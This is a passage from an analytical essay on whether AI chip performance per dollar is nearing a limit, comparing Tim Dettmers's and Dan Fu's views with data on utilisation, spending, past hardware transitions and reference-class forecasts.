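| V100 | 2017 | 21 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12.4 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 208 | 2,500 | 12.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 4,000 | 11.9 |

Chips' 16-bit speed per transistor more than quadrupled in 2017, when tensor cores arrived, doubled with the H100, and has been flat since. Design improvements seem to come in jumps, and between jumps a chip's 16-bit speed rises only with its transistor count.

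For those periods, the comparison with transistors is almost exact, and the measure that matters is the price per transistor. Nvidia's price per billion transistors fell from about $325 in the H100 to about $200 in the GB300. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of that fall came from denser dies and the rest from a lower price per die.

Prices could fall further without any technical progress. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference arises because Epoch prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. Strong competition could therefore roughly double performance per dollar by reducing margins, but this would be a one-time gain.

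### Unused capacity in existing chips

Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego and is vice president of kernels at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI runs AI models for customers, and kernels are the low-level programs that do the calculations on a GPU. Fu accepts that hardware has constraints, but thinks a chip's past peak performance is a poor guide because AI systems use so little of that peak.

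According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises Fu's essay, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and chips that answer users' requests often reach less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could raise these shares. Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and have yet to make full use of clusters with 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

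The gain Fu argues for has a limit, because chips cannot exceed 100% of their peak performance. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply delivered performance by five, equal to about four years of growth at Epoch's rate. A more realistic rise to 40% would equal less than two years. If chips that answer requests run at 5%, the maximum gain is a factor of 20. These gains are large but one-off, much like those from the features on Dettmers's list.

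Some of the unused capacity may also be unusable. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle in the meantime. Operators can reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each read serves all of them. Dettmers says the most efficient systems therefore need many users. He uses the term "useless FLOPS" for arithmetic capacity that memory cannot keep supplied with data. He attributes low utilisation to the limit on moving data, while Fu sees it mainly as a problem that programmers can solve.

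Recent data favour Fu so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' capacity to run models that covers arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Over a year, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If moving data were increasingly limiting progress, we would expect the index to have grown more slowly than computing power. But better racks may account for much of the difference, and Dettmers had allowed for gains from racks until 2026 or 2027.

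Fu's point about lag also has support. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so the models of 2026 probably show only part of what 4-bit hardware can do. A claim by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is harder to check. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia, he argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a factor of 100, which takes almost seven doublings. Better utilisation could supply two or three of them in training, so the rest would have to come from changes to the models or the chips.

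Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026). According to the episode description, Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu again stressed utilisation. Both can be right, because chips could stop improving while software makes existing ones several times as productive. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) similarly cautions that software and algorithms often bring large speed-ups without better hardware. Forecasts of how much useful work a dollar will buy should include those gains, but they don't show whether chips themselves have peaked.

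### One design after another

If Fu is right, existing designs will take longer to reach their limit. A more ambitious answer to Dettmers is that computing has gone through many designs, and each time progress in one slowed, another took over. On this view, GPUs are one design in a series, as the turbojet was in flight, and their limit is not the limit of AI hardware. The argument assumes that buyers want computation and don't care what produces it, and that new designs will keep coming.

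Performance per dollar improved at roughly the same pace before and after the last changeover, from conventional processors to GPUs, a very different kind of chip. This gives some support to this view. In a comparison by Epoch AI, performance per dollar doubled every 2.32 years over the history of conventional processors and every 2.30 years for GPUs on 16-bit numbers up to 2021. The leading GPUs of that period improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

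Tensor cores show the same thing on a smaller scale. Using data up to 2023, Epoch AI estimated that they made AI calculations on 16-bit numbers roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On the GB300 the ratio is about 31. This advantage kept growing for years after tensor cores appeared, although Dettmers treats them as a feature that chips could gain only once. Rubin's ratio is also about 31, so the growth has stopped for now.

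It is hard to name the technology that will come next. In the comments on Dettmers's post, Dirk Bruere objects that it ignores analog hardware such as memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance and can calculate with it directly. He says these promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient. Such claims are common for technologies that nobody yet sells in large numbers, and many of those technologies never reach the market.

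In his LessWrong comment, Dettmers himself once predicted that AI would switch to wafer-scale chips within a few years, and he thought quantum computers might overtake conventional ones in 2035. Cerebras sells wafer-scale chips, but most AI computing still runs on ordinary dies. His example suggests that people who expect a technology to be replaced can still be wrong about what will replace it or when.

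GPUs were also a mature product when AI developers adopted them, an advantage the next design may lack. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games. AI developers could use the existing factories and much of the existing software. A memristor computer would have to start from almost nothing, and if even a number format takes three or four years to spread, a new kind of hardware will probably take longer. It is therefore reasonable to expect a successor to GPUs in the 2040s, but that prospect is a weak argument against a slowdown before 2030.

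### Railways and telephone networks

The comparisons so far concern performance per chip or per dollar. The total computing power of all AI chips also depends on how much companies spend, so its growth is more like that of a railway network.

According to Epoch's sales data, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew by a factor of 40, and spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Even if Dettmers were right that chips have peaked, total computing power could keep growing for as long as investors kept paying for more chips.

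The figures also weaken the last step of his argument, that costs began growing exponentially only when GPUs stopped improving. Epoch AI found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputers had already been doubling every 13 months.

Second Thoughts compares the AI boom with the early Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because it ran on telephone cables, modems and computers that people already had. AI likewise began with spare capacity in the chip industry. Growth is fast while existing capacity lasts and slows once each addition needs a new factory or power station. The slower growth of new AI computing power since 2023 fits this account, although a single slowdown could have other causes.

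Past build-outs suggest that spending can stop abruptly while use continues to grow. Investment in British railways fell sharply after 1847, but the network kept expanding for decades. Telephone companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than they could sell, and internet traffic kept rising after many of their investors lost their money. If AI follows this pattern, annual spending and total use will follow quite different curves.

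A railway line lasts for decades, however, while most owners expect to replace AI chips within several years. If investment stopped, the stock of computing power would shrink as chips wore out. Some evidence suggests that chips keep their value longer than this replacement schedule implies. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. A shortage of new chips can raise the value of old ones, and so can better software.

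Researchers disagree about which input will run short first. Dylan Patel expects ASML's chip-printing machines to be the main constraint by 2030 and sees no problem supplying power in the United States. In autumn 2026 his firm, SemiAnalysis, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and forecast that 50 gigawatts would be added in 2027. It was less confident about 2028 because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

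The limit on spending is harder to forecast. Sales are now $60 billion a quarter, or $240 billion a year. If spending grows by two-thirds annually, as 2.5-fold growth in computing power would require, it will reach about $3 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of what the American economy now produces in a year. The history of railways and telephone networks gives good reason to expect spending to level off before then, but it can't be used to predict at what level. That depends on how much customers will pay for AI, just as railway profits depended on passengers and freight.

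### Animals and their food

Dettmers also draws on biology. He writes that food supply limits the size of any animal's brain, and that a primate's neuron count can be calculated from the calories it eats. Humans got more energy from their food by cooking it, but he thinks they have now reached the limit, because a mother could not feed herself and a child with a still larger brain. He concludes that digital computation is close to a similar limit.

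This is a carrying capacity applied to one body instead of a population, and it holds only if the energy supply is fixed. A primate can eat only what its habitat provides and its gut can digest, but the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity, and Nvidia's next chip will do more with each joule. Cooking, Dettmers's own example, raised the limit, as industrialisation did for the populations of England and Japan. A data centre also doesn't have to fit inside one body, although, as he points out, the delays in connecting more machines grow with distance.

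Brains are in some ways a better argument for the other side. Jeff Brower, another reader who commented on the post, notes that the human brain runs on about 40 watts while AI systems use megawatts. Dettmers had put the brain's figure at 20 watts in his LessWrong comment. If matter can be arranged to compute that efficiently, physics allows progress beyond present chips. Dettmers argued in the same comment that silicon built as densely as a brain would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it. That may well be true, but those limits apply to one material and one way of making things.

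The growth of AI hardware resembles population growth more closely in the early part of the curve, because revenue from existing chips helps pay for new ones, much as existing yeast cells produce new cells. But no quantity in the AI industry is fixed like the sugar in a flask of yeast, so the comparison can't be used to estimate the curve's ceiling.

### The same trend against two reference cases

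An example shows how much depends on the choice of comparison case. Epoch's measure of performance per dollar stood at 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025 and had been growing by 49% a year with no clear sign of slowing. In the early 2000s, two other measures of chips, clock speed and the number of transistors per chip, were in the same position after rising steadily for about three decades.

Over the following twenty years, Intel's top clock speed rose from 3.8 to 6.2 gigahertz, a factor of 1.6. Transistor counts continued to double about every two years, which makes a factor of roughly 1,000. Applied to performance per dollar, the two cases give:

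| Reference case | Further growth | Implied level (bit-operations per second per dollar) | Date at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.6-fold | 2.3 × 10¹² | Early 2027 |
| Transistors per chip | 1,000-fold or more | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ or more | 2043 or later |

The implied levels differ by a factor of about 600. Clock speed implies that rapid growth ends at almost the same date Dettmers gave, while transistor counts allow at least another 17 years. Transistor counts have not finished growing, so 1,000 is a lower bound. The trend's own data are not enough to choose between the two cases, because neither measure had slowed much by 2003.

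Choosing a comparison case by what stopped its growth helps only a little. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and designers can get around heat by adding more circuits that run at the same speed, so performance per dollar looks more like transistor count. But buyers pay for every transistor, and the cost of making one now falls slowly, if at all, which makes cost per transistor a third possible comparison. If 16-bit operations per transistor also stay flat, this third case implies that 16-bit performance per dollar will hardly grow unless Nvidia accepts lower margins.

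Nvidia's Rubin chip will provide an early test once its selling price is known. When Nvidia announced it, SemiAnalysis put its 4-bit speed at more than three times that of the previous generation. Without the speedup from zeros in the data, the gain is 2.3-fold, to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ bit-operations per second. If Rubin costs less than about $60,000, it will provide more computation per dollar than the clock-speed case allows for the next twenty years. At that price, though, it would do only 13% more 16-bit operations per dollar than the GB300, and Dettmers could reasonably attribute the rest of the gain to using numbers with fewer bits.
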